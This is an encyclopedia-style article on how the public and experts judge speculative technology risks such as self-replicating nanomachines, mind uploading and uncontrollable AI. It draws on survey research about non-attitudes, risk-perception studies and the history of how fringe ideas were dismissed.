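# How the public judges speculative technology risks, and why such risks are dismissed as fringe

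## What a speculative technology risk is, and what calling it fringe means

A speculative technology risk is a possible harm from a technology that does not yet exist, or does not yet exist in its dangerous form. Writers have warned of such harms decades before anyone could build the technology. The best-known warnings concern microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit, human minds that run on computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes its makers' control. Psychologists, political scientists and sociologists of science study how people with very little information form opinions about such warnings, and how scientists, journalists and officials come to treat one warning as serious and another as not worth discussing.

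### Three examples

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would build objects by placing reactive molecules precisely. An assembler could in principle build more assemblers, and if they ran on common materials, they might keep copying themselves. The technical book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People soon called this scenario grey goo.

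In *Existential Risks* (2002), which later work on catastrophic risk often cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried less about an accident with self-replicating machines than about an attack. Careful engineers could leave out self-replication, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, but someone who wanted to destroy life would skip those precautions. Bostrom also thought a destructive replicator would be easier to develop than a defence against one. Drexler's own account changed over time. In a 2004 paper, reported in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though the laws of physics still allow runaway ones.

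Mind uploading would transfer a person's mind from the brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's computations. Many of its advocates hope to escape death this way. Bostrom describes how an upload could then become dangerous. It could become more intelligent by running faster than a brain or on more hardware, and at some point it might be clever enough to redesign itself, with each new version better at designing the next. If that happened quickly, one upload could far surpass everyone else, prevent others from uploading, and shape the world to its own preferences.

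The third example is AI beyond human control. Bostrom imagines a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. In this story, a badly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it cause the disaster without any malice. Unlike assemblers and uploads, AI already exists, but the dangerous form, a system that people can neither correct nor switch off, is still speculative.

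### Existential risk and transhumanism

All three scenarios are also existential risks, meaning that they could cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future. Bostrom reached the idea by sorting harms by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in severity. By comparison, a stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and a recession in one country is a local, endurable one. A genocide is terminal but local, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

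Speculative technology risks and existential risks overlap, but they are not the same. A large asteroid could end human life, but that risk does not come from technology. A drug that made its users cleverer and crueller would be a speculative technology risk, but far from an existential one.

Writers also use "existential risk" in different senses. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by a think tank called the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that many writers use the term to mean only extinction. This matters when reading surveys, because a question about extinction leaves out other outcomes that Bostrom's definition includes, such as a world dictatorship that never ends, or a future in which people live on indefinitely but never develop into "posthumanity". Many people would not regard the second outcome as a catastrophe, and calling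 it one assumes a particular view of what the future is for.

That view is transhumanism, which holds that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. The movement grew up later, around people who wanted to freeze the dead for future revival (cryonics) and around futurist circles in California in the 1980s. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Farman, an anthropologist and a critic of the movement, argues that its core is the belief that the mind is fundamentally information, so that machines could be conscious and could one day make flesh-and-blood humans obsolete. That description fits one wing better than the whole movement, since other transhumanists care mainly about longer lives and improved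 bodies. The overlap in people matters more than these beliefs to how the warnings were received. Bostrom published the paper on existential risk four years after he helped found the association, so readers who found transhumanism absurd had a ready reason to ignore the paper.

### Why these risks are hard to judge

Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. For car crashes or house fires, they get the probability by counting past cases. No assembler has ever escaped, so there are no cases to count. Bostrom adds that societies learned to manage epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves no survivors. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence that such disasters are unlikely, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has lasted, however rare such planets may be.

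With no record to consult, people rely on arguments about what is possible, and these can overstate or understate the risk. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because a risk exists for a decision-maker whenever the available knowledge leaves some probability of disaster. On this account, a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens.

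Many academic papers debate whether dangerous AI is feasible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI, found 233 entries, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt with the subject at length. They criticized many of these papers for defining dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness and then assuming that such states would arrive with better performance. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any AI depends on. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that forecasts of runaway machine intelligence assume long periods of accelerating growth, even though hardware progress is slowing and each new research result takes more effort.

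These complaints about the papers are fair, but they are weaker evidence about the danger itself. Bostrom's calculating machine needs no inner life to be dangerous, and a system can get out of control without growing without limit if it outmatches the people trying to stop it. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries, which their search excluded, so the 81 papers may not contain the best case for either side.

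Dates are also hard to estimate. Several of the papers cite a survey in which AI experts, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. A third suggested that clear signs might appear only in the last two years before the event. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, so the particular dates are out of date, but the range still shows how much the forecasts differ. They also argue that giving a figure makes an author seem more precise than frankly describing the uncertainty would. That is a good reason to ask where a number came from, but not to refuse all estimates, since an official who ignores a risk has in effect made an estimate too.

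### Two meanings of "fringe"

People who call an idea fringe may mean that the evidence for it is poor, or that those who hold it lack standing, so nobody in the field feels obliged to answer them. In ordinary speech, people mix these two meanings. Strictly, an idea is fringe when the people in a field do not treat its holders as serious participants, whether or not the idea is false.

Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, defends a neutral use of this kind, in which a fringe theory is one that mainstream science does not recognize. A rough measure of this is how rarely the theory appears in the journals of its own discipline. A second measure is whether the theory focuses on anomalies or reinterprets familiar data. The third is how many scientific norms the theory breaks. Those norms include both acceptable evidence and a proposer with the right training, which shows how hard it is to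 keep the two meanings apart.

Working scientists rely heavily on reputation when deciding what to take seriously. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, list the reasons physicists gave for ignoring a published paper that questioned the basis of their work on gravitational waves. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of achievement, and the style was off. Only one reason concerned the content, and it amounted to saying that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins and colleagues do not object to this. Knowing what to ignore is part of an expert's skill, and a physicist who answered every such paper would do little else. Collins and colleagues advise policy-makers to start from the mainstream consensus.

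That works well so long as standing tracks evidence, but the history of meteorites includes a case where it did not. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) describes a fall in Croatia one evening in May 1751. People across a wide area heard an enormous explosion and saw a ball of fire break in two, and some saw a mass of iron fall into a ploughed field. Seven witnesses from widely separated places gave sworn testimony, which went to the imperial collection in Vienna with the 71-pound iron. Andreas Stütz, the collection's assistant director, published the testimony in 1790. He saw the marks of fire on the metal and granted that the witnesses had no reason to agree on a falsehood. But he wrote that in an enlightened age it would be "unpardonable to regard such fairy tales as likely", and he attributed the iron to lightning.

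Stütz had reasons to doubt that iron could fall from the sky. Newton had taught that space beyond the Moon contained no small bodies, so there was nowhere for it to fall from. Scholars had already shown that many supposed "thunderstones" were fossils or prehistoric axe heads, and the same popular tradition told of rains of blood and milk. In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), a study of the meteorite dispute, the sociologist Ron Westrum argues that scholars also had no independent way to check what witnesses had seen, and that accepting such reports would have given jurists, clergymen and peasants some control over scientific facts. Ridicule also played a part. The Italian scholar Tata could at first hardly keep from laughing at a report of a fallen stone. Westrum records that after receiving the stone itself and an affidavit, Tata waited 39 years to publish.

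Opinion then changed quickly. In 1794 Ernst Chladni, a physicist with a doctorate in law, compared 18 reported falls and found the accounts so alike across the centuries that he believed the witnesses. Critics attacked him for trusting folk tales. Four widely publicised falls followed within a few years, and in 1802 the chemist Edward Howard linked the stones to irons said to have fallen from the sky by reporting nickel in both the irons and the stones' metal grains. The last sceptics were persuaded when nearly 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy in April 1803. For half a century the peasants' claim had had no standing despite decent evidence, while the doctrine of empty space had been held in the highest regard, although Chladni could find no physical basis for it.

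One dismissed idea that was later accepted does not show that dismissed ideas usually are. The case was also easier to settle than a speculative technology risk, because chemists could analyse the stones in a laboratory, while no assembler exists to analyse. When evidence cannot settle a question soon, who is speaking matters more, and so does boundary-work, the sociologists' term for what scientists say and do to mark some people and ideas as outside science.

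### Who judges, and what they judge

Four groups judge these risks, under different pressures. Most members of the public know little about the technology and lose nothing by being wrong in a survey. Scientists in the field know the technology best, but lurid warnings about their subject threaten its reputation and funding. It is not always clear which field is relevant, since a claim about runaway assemblers, for example, draws on chemistry, ecology and military strategy. Journalists need stories, and a possible catastrophe makes a good one. Officials have limited money and attention, and they answer both for neglecting real dangers and for acting on imaginary ones.

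Members of these groups can also seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. One may be judging whether a risk is real, meaning that the harm is likely enough to matter. Another may be saying how much the risk worries them, and a third whether it should take priority over other uses of the same money and attention. A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others. An astronomer may be certain that a large asteroid will hit the Earth one day and want a bigger budget for telescopes, but not worry about the impact. A parent may find the thought of uncontrollable AI frightening and still want the government to deal with hospital waiting lists first.

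The public argument over AI mixes all of this together. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered signatures for a statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That is a demand about priority, and it presupposes a belief that the risk is real. Some of the critics whom Bareis and colleagues describe reject that belief and call the idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded. Others object that the debate draws money and regulators' attention away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. These critics could accept that the risk is real and still oppose the demand.

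In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues write that the subject had, not long before, belonged to expert circles and science fiction novels. Many people tell pollsters that they worry about outcomes that experts and officials long treated as unserious. The public may have noticed a danger that specialists had professional reasons to overlook, or the specialists may have been right and the worry may be a passing answer to a question that few respondents had considered before.

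## How people answer survey questions about risks they have barely considered

Suppose a telephone interviewer asks someone who has never thought about nanotechnology whether its benefits will outweigh its risks. The person has a few seconds to reply. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman summarize psychologists' account of how people answer survey questions. The person works out what the question is about, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a view, and fits that view to one of the answers on offer.

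The associations a word brings to mind and the answers on offer can both change the result. "Nano" might bring to mind small electronics, or a film in which tiny robots destroy a city. If the interviewer offers only "benefits" and "risks", someone who thinks the answer depends on what people make with the technology has to pick one or decline to answer.

### What people have in their heads

Pollsters usually assume that people already have an attitude and report it when asked. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman thought this implausible for most issues. In their account, people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons to favour one side or the other, many of which conflict. They give the example of a man, interviewed by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve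 their money, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He had many opinions on the subject, and his answer depended on which of them he was thinking about.

An earlier question in a survey can bring to mind a consideration that changes later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. The earlier question had made people think about fairness. They may well have cared about fairness all along, but without the prompt many did not apply it to communist reporters.

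Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, published the same year, sets out a fuller model. In this model, people receive messages from politicians, experts and the media, and those who follow public affairs receive more of them. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their values, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The messages they accept become considerations. When asked a survey question, they sample the considerations that come to mind most easily, often because they encountered them recently, and answer with a rough average.

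If this is right, a technology that nobody has built yet is very hard to poll people about. Most people have heard little about it, so a single news story or a phrase in the question can be all they have to go on. They also can't easily tell which messages fit their values, so they accept most of what they hear. If the early coverage is favourable, public opinion will be too, even though hardly anyone has weighed the risks.

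### Converse and the non-attitude

The political scientist Philip Converse took a harsher view in 1964, arguing that many survey answers are non-attitudes, which people make up on the spot because they had no opinion before the interviewer asked. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence, which includes interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations between people's answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

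Converse doubted that people had really changed their minds. The overall percentages hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as closely as answers two years apart, although real changes of mind should have built up over time.

Converse suggested that some people had fixed views and everyone else answered at random. Suppose that 20 people in 100 have firm views on a yes-or-no question and the other 80 toss a coin. In a second interview, about 40 of the coin-tossers will switch sides and about 40 will repeat their first answer by chance. Only 20 of the 60 people who give the same answer twice therefore have a firm view. If Converse's model is right, the 40 switchers should show no correlation between their second answers and their answers in a third interview, while the other 60 should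 show a correlation of about one third. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the real data fitted this pattern almost perfectly. On other questions the fit was close, with a little real change of opinion as well.

Other researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued that people had stable attitudes, which poor questions measured badly. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Smith thought that both camps drew the line too sharply, and that opinions lie on a continuum from nonexistent, through loose and changeable, to settled. This seems right, and Zaller and Feldman's model helps explain it. Someone with two or three weak considerations about nanotechnology can answer a question about it, but may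 well answer differently next month.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Researchers can catch people making up answers by asking about something on which they cannot have an opinion. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26 to 31% offered opinions.

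Most of these opinions disappeared when interviewers made it easy to give none. Sturgis and Smith's *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) reports that the share of people giving an opinion fell from about a third to about one in ten when interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" first. HuffPost's *Beware* (2013) describes another of Bishop's experiments, in which the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share from 24% to 4%. A poll on an unfamiliar risk can therefore produce many opinions or few, depending on whether people can easily decline to answer.

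The people who did answer mostly guessed what the question was about and drew on attitudes they already had. In 2006, Sturgis and Smith asked British adults about two bills that did not exist. About a fifth to a quarter chose the middle answer, "neither support nor oppose". Another 15% took a side on the "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on the "Agricultural Trade Bill". Labour voters were more likely to support the trade bill, probably because they took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries, which were in the news at the time. In Smith's reconstruction of similar answers in the United States, someone who wants lower inflation guesses that a Monetary Control Act would reduce it, and so supports the act. The actual Monetary Control Act dealt with bank regulation, so the answer reflects the person's attitude to inflation rather than to the act.

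Sturgis and Smith also found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to give these answers, while people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer asked about it first, perhaps because people who had just claimed to follow politics felt they ought to have a view. A pollster who counts only people who say they follow a subject may therefore keep many of the made-up answers.

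People who know nothing about a policy can still judge it by what they think of a politician linked to it. In 1995 the Washington Post asked about the invented Public Affairs Act again, this time telling people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reports that 43% expressed an opinion. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the experiment in 2013, with "unsure" as one of the options. When the question said only that "some people" supported repeal, 15% took a side. When it named President Obama as the supporter, 39% of Republicans disagreed with repeal, compared with 3% of Democrats.

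People can also call an issue important while knowing little about it. In a 1970s Gallup survey that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, though a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Of those who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget was out of balance, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant. Smith suspects that some people with no feelings about budgets said "important" because it seemed the proper answer. People who have never thought about runaway nanomachines might do the same when asked how seriously the government should take the risk.

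### Why so few people feared nanotechnology

Surveys about nanotechnology showed researchers how people judge a real technology that many had not heard of. Drexler had made the word famous with molecular assemblers, but by the 2000s it mostly meant work on ordinary products and materials at a scale below about 100 billionths of a metre. *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (2009), by Terre Satterfield and colleagues, pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. About three times as many people saw more benefit than risk as saw the reverse, and 44% had no view.

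When Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher, and colleagues compared American households with 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers, the scientists were more concerned about health and pollution. Researchers had expected more public fear, because the public had seen greater risks than scientists did in nuclear power and genetically modified food, and nanotechnology was likewise new, hard to understand and invisible. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) quotes Scheufele as explaining that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research, rather than reporting problems.

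Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein described people as "cognitive misers", who make judgments with whatever information is at hand and do not look for more. Scheufele argues that it is sensible for most people to form a view of nanotechnology without first becoming amateur scientists, just as many air travellers trust regulators to make flying safer. The political scientist Samuel Popkin calls this "low-information rationality".

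For nanotechnology, Scheufele and Lewenstein thought the mass media supplied the shortcut. Coverage was limited and mostly treated nanotechnology as a science or business story, so the little that reached people was encouraging. In their national survey, reported in UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, only 16% of respondents felt even somewhat informed. Of those who had heard of nanotechnology, 59% supported it, compared with 28% of those who had not. About half of those who had never heard of it still agreed that it could bring benefits in areas such as medicine and national defence.

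The gap between 59% and 28% fits Zaller's model, since people who had received more messages had mostly received favourable ones. But people who like science are also more likely to read about new technologies, and they might have supported nanotechnology without reading about it. In *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, Besley (2010) found that general attitudes to science were among the most consistent predictors of views on nanotechnology, and thought media coverage was too rare to be driving the debate. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. In either case, people were relying on a judgment from elsewhere, much as the British voters did with the trade bill.

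These favourable opinions were also easy to change. Besley describes a telephone experiment that gave people one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology. Descriptions that mentioned only risks, or only benefits, changed how people judged the balance between the two. In *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), Satterfield likewise warned about the pooled surveys: "Judgments could go either way."

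The 44% with no view are hard to interpret too. In a 2004 European survey that Besley cites, 53% said they did not know enough to judge whether nanotechnology would improve their lives, while 29% expected an improvement and 6% expected things to get worse. Some people who don't take sides have no opinion, but others are torn. In the American election surveys that Smith examined, between a third and a half of those who did not take a side were ambivalent. An official who treated all undecided people as ignorant would overlook those who had already noticed reasons for worry.

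The surveys also provide little evidence of what people think about grey goo. In most of them, people judged nanotechnology as a whole, and a person could reasonably approve of better medicines and electronics while finding self-replicating machines alarming.

### Testing whether an attitude is real

Researchers can test whether polls on unfamiliar technologies measure real attitudes. Someone with a real attitude should give much the same answer a few months later, or when the pollster changes a few words in the question. The attitude should also affect what the person does, if there is a way to act on it.

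In *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?*, a response to a book by Bishop, the political scientist Benjamin Page argues that well-designed questions usually reveal coherent collective preferences, even on obscure issues. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large sample, so the average can be informative even when many individual answers are not. Average opinion on AI, for example, was steady in a survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), which asked Americans the same question in 82 separate weeks between 2020 and 2022. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), the average never fell below the midpoint.

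But an average can stay steady even when individuals' views do not. Converse's coin-tossers would produce a steady average, because about as many of them switch in each direction. If the wording favours one answer, they could even produce a lasting majority.

To find out whether people's answers are stable, researchers have to question the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The correlation between their first and second answers to a question about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years was 0.64.

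To interpret that number, suppose that each answer is a fixed attitude *A* plus a new random error *e* each time. The correlation between two answers is then var(*A*) / (var(*A*) + var(*e*)), where "var" is the variance, a measure of how much something differs from person to person. A correlation of 0.64 would mean that 64% of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people and 36% is noise. But Converse's model can produce the same correlation if 64% of people never change their answer and 36% answer at random, with a similar spread of answers in both groups. Researchers would need a third interview to distinguish the two cases, by checking whether the people who switched were consistent afterwards.

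Either way, a correlation of 0.64 would be unlikely if nearly everyone were making up an answer. The same people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month had a correlation of 0.66. Some of them will have changed their habits, but opinions about AI's impact were about as stable as people's accounts of their own behaviour. Answers to older political questions have often been less stable. Zaller and Feldman report that in 1980 only 45 to 55% of Americans gave the same answer six months apart on relations with Russia and on government services, when about 30% would have done so by chance.

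The Annenberg figure slightly overstates how consistent the public's answers are, because it leaves out about 150 panel members, presumably because they answered "not sure" at least once. A lower correlation does not necessarily mean a weaker attitude. On building data centres in respondents' own area, the correlation was 0.55, but opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. Random answers would not produce such a large shift in one direction, so some people had probably changed their minds.

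People also distinguished between subjects. In the first survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 5% expected it to help the United States compete with China. The share who were not sure was 30% for China and 10% for medical research. These differences suggest that people did not feel obliged to have an opinion on everything.

Rewording the question is a harsher test, and early opinions on nanotechnology changed under it. Answers to polls on AI and human extinction also depend on wording. But a large change in the answers does not prove that people had no attitude. In the experiment about Soviet journalists, the extra question reminded respondents of a principle they already accepted. Zaller and Feldman add that such effects appear among well-informed people as well as uninformed ones.

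There is less evidence on behaviour. In the summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Opinions and use are therefore correlated, but people may avoid AI because they distrust it, or distrust it because they have not used it. A few studies of nanotechnology came closer to behaviour by asking about food that people might buy. In one that Besley reviews, people found food with health benefits from nanotechnology less attractive than unmodified food, which suggests that people can approve of a technology in general without wanting it in their food.

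The pollster David Moore proposed a more direct test of how much an opinion matters to the person who gives it. As *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* explains, Moore asks people whether they would be upset if the government ignored their preference. He calls an opinion "directive" if they would be upset and "permissive" if they would not. A politician has much less to fear from a permissive majority than from a directive one of the same size.

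These tests suggest that polls do measure something, though not always people's views of the risk itself. Early polls on nanotechnology mostly measured how people felt about science in general and what the question had just told them. By 2026 many Americans had fairly stable expectations about AI, but Annenberg asked about matters such as jobs, privacy and children's safety, not extinction. Converse and colleagues expected steadier answers to questions close to everyday life. Whether AI will cause human extinction is far from everyday life, so answers about it may be less stable.

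## How dread, disgust and fiction shape judgments of future technology

People who know few facts about a technology can still have strong feelings about it. They may recoil from the idea of a chip in the brain without ever having read about neurosurgery, or find a robot uprising silly without ever having written software. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied which features of a danger frighten people. More recently, some have asked the same questions about technologies that do not exist yet.

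### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to rate hazards on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying scales. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic placed 81 hazards on the two most important scales.

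Slovic called the first scale dread. A hazard scores high if people feel they can't control it, expect it to kill many at once, and think the people it endangers aren't the ones who benefit. A hazard scores high on the second scale, unfamiliarity, if it is new, invisible, poorly understood, or slow to show its effects. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both scales and bicycles low on both. People dreaded nuclear war but thought they understood it, while microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but not dreadful. Genetic engineering was among the most unfamiliar hazards.

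The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings instead mostly followed the number of deaths they expected each year. In a study of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a small group of risk experts ranked it 20th. Nobody has a death rate for a speculative technology risk, so experts can't use the measure that set their judgments apart from the public's.

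Slovic's respondents did not rate molecular assemblers or AI beyond human control. Both would presumably score high on dread and unfamiliarity, since they could kill everyone and are new and invisible. But unfamiliarity alone does not seem to frighten people much. Few people in the early surveys feared nanotechnology, though it was unfamiliar too.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticised this research for averaging people's ratings of each hazard, which hides how much people disagree. When he analysed individual answers, the scales explained only about a fifth of the differences in perceived risk. The predictions improved when he added a question about whether the technology tampered with nature, an idea that comes up repeatedly in surveys on human enhancement.

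### Feelings, memories and distance

People also judge a danger by how much they like its source. Among real technologies, large risks tend to come with large benefits, because few people would tolerate a dangerous technology that was also useless. Yet the more useful a technology seems to people, the safer they tend to think it is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found that this tendency grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, people who read that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. The researchers concluded that people derive both judgments from an overall good or bad feeling, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. If they are right, a promoter who persuades people that nanomachines will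 cure cancer may also make runaway nanomachines seem less likely.

Another shortcut is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues later asked Americans how many people died of various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Newspapers report fatal crashes but rarely deaths from diabetes.

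No self-replicating nanomachine has ever escaped human control, so people have to imagine such an event. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Asking people to picture an unfamiliar catastrophe could therefore make it seem less likely if they can't picture it.

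Psychological distance may add to the difficulty. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Students asked to describe reading a science fiction book tended to mention things like turning pages if they would be reading it tomorrow, but were more likely to mention broadening their horizons if they would be reading it next year. So a disaster expected in 2100 may seem important in principle without frightening anyone. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments mostly dealt with everyday activities a few months or a year away.

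### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people think human extinction is far worse than any other disaster, as their dread of hazards that could kill many at once might suggest. The study had about 2,500 participants from Britain and the United States. It adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

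Nearly everyone agrees on the order, so the researchers asked which gap was larger. Someone who mainly counts deaths will say the first gap is larger, because 80% of humanity dies in the first step and only another 20% in the second. Parfit thought the second gap was much larger, because after a partial catastrophe humanity could recover and continue for a very long time. Extinction would be uniquely bad in the sense that it would end that future.

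In the basic version, just under a quarter of participants agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad. The share rose to about two-fifths when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. It was a little under half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and about the same when the question was about zebras instead of humans. About three-quarters agreed when they were told that a surviving humanity would go on to build a far better world.

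Schubert and colleagues infer that most people focus on the immediate deaths and do not think of the lost future unless reminded of it. The infertility version supports this inference because it removes the deaths and leaves the loss of the future. But participants who disagreed with Parfit may not have overlooked anything. Philosophers dispute whether it is bad for people never to be born, and most participants still thought the first gap was larger after being reminded of the long-term consequences. Advocates of work on existential risk often argue from the size of the lost future, so many listeners may accept that extinction would be terrible without accepting that it deserves priority over smaller catastrophes.

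### An early fear of thinking machines

People can have mixed feelings about a single technology. In 1963, when few Americans had seen a computer, interviewers asked a national sample of about 3,000 adults what they thought of "electronic brain machines". Robert Lee, an IBM researcher, analysed the answers in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970) with the same kind of statistical method that Slovic later used.

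Lee found two sets of beliefs about computers. In one, the computer was a useful tool that would help science, business and government. In the other, it was an "awesome thinking machine" that could do what human minds do, and people who held this view tended to find computers strange and frightening. The two sets were almost independent, so people who valued computers as tools were about as likely as anyone else to fear them as rivals.

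This limits how much the affect heuristic can explain, since the people in Lee's survey did not derive every judgment from one overall feeling. It also complicates later polls, because asking whether people support AI in general may capture what they think of a tool and miss a fear of machines that think. That fear existed before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation, so it probably came more from the phrase "electronic brain" and popular stories about robots than from experience with computers.

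### Uploading a mind

Mind uploading gives psychologists a purer test of feeling because nobody has experienced it. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 people for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* They recruited 268 Americans online for the first. For the next two, they tested 160 and then 221 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, where they had set up a small laboratory. For the last, 303 Finnish students completed an online questionnaire.

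All participants read a story about a scientist who puts microscopic machines into his own body. The machines replace his brain cells one at a time and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then said how much they agreed with statements such as that his actions should be illegal.

The strongest and most consistent predictors of how people judged the scientist were moral purity and familiarity with science fiction. People high in purity, who treat chastity and decency as serious moral matters, condemned him more, while science fiction fans condemned him less. In the American study, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more disapproval, after controlling for religion and interest in science fiction. All these differences together explained about a fifth of the variation in people's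 answers, compared with only 9% in the student study.

In the last two studies, people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as hearing strangers have sex, also disapproved more of mind upload. Disgust at germs and dirt was not linked to disapproval. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that biology may play a part, but a correlation between two questionnaires is weak evidence for that. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says the group has found the link repeatedly and still cannot explain it.

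Changing where the mind went in the story (a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee) made no measurable difference, though with about 40 people in each group the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Whether the scientist's heart stopped didn't matter either. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself. They also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, and take this as a sign that people did not see it as suicide. But they describe the suicide scale as giving higher scores to people who approve of suicide. If they scored it that way in the analysis, the result means that people who approved of suicide were more accepting of uploading.

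The evidence does not suggest that uploading revolts most people. Asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, participants gave average ratings of only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7, although disgust helps to explain why some people object more than others. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a later study of 1,007 people using a similar story, average approval was close to the middle of the scale. It was 4.6 out of 7 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.2 among the unsure, and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife.

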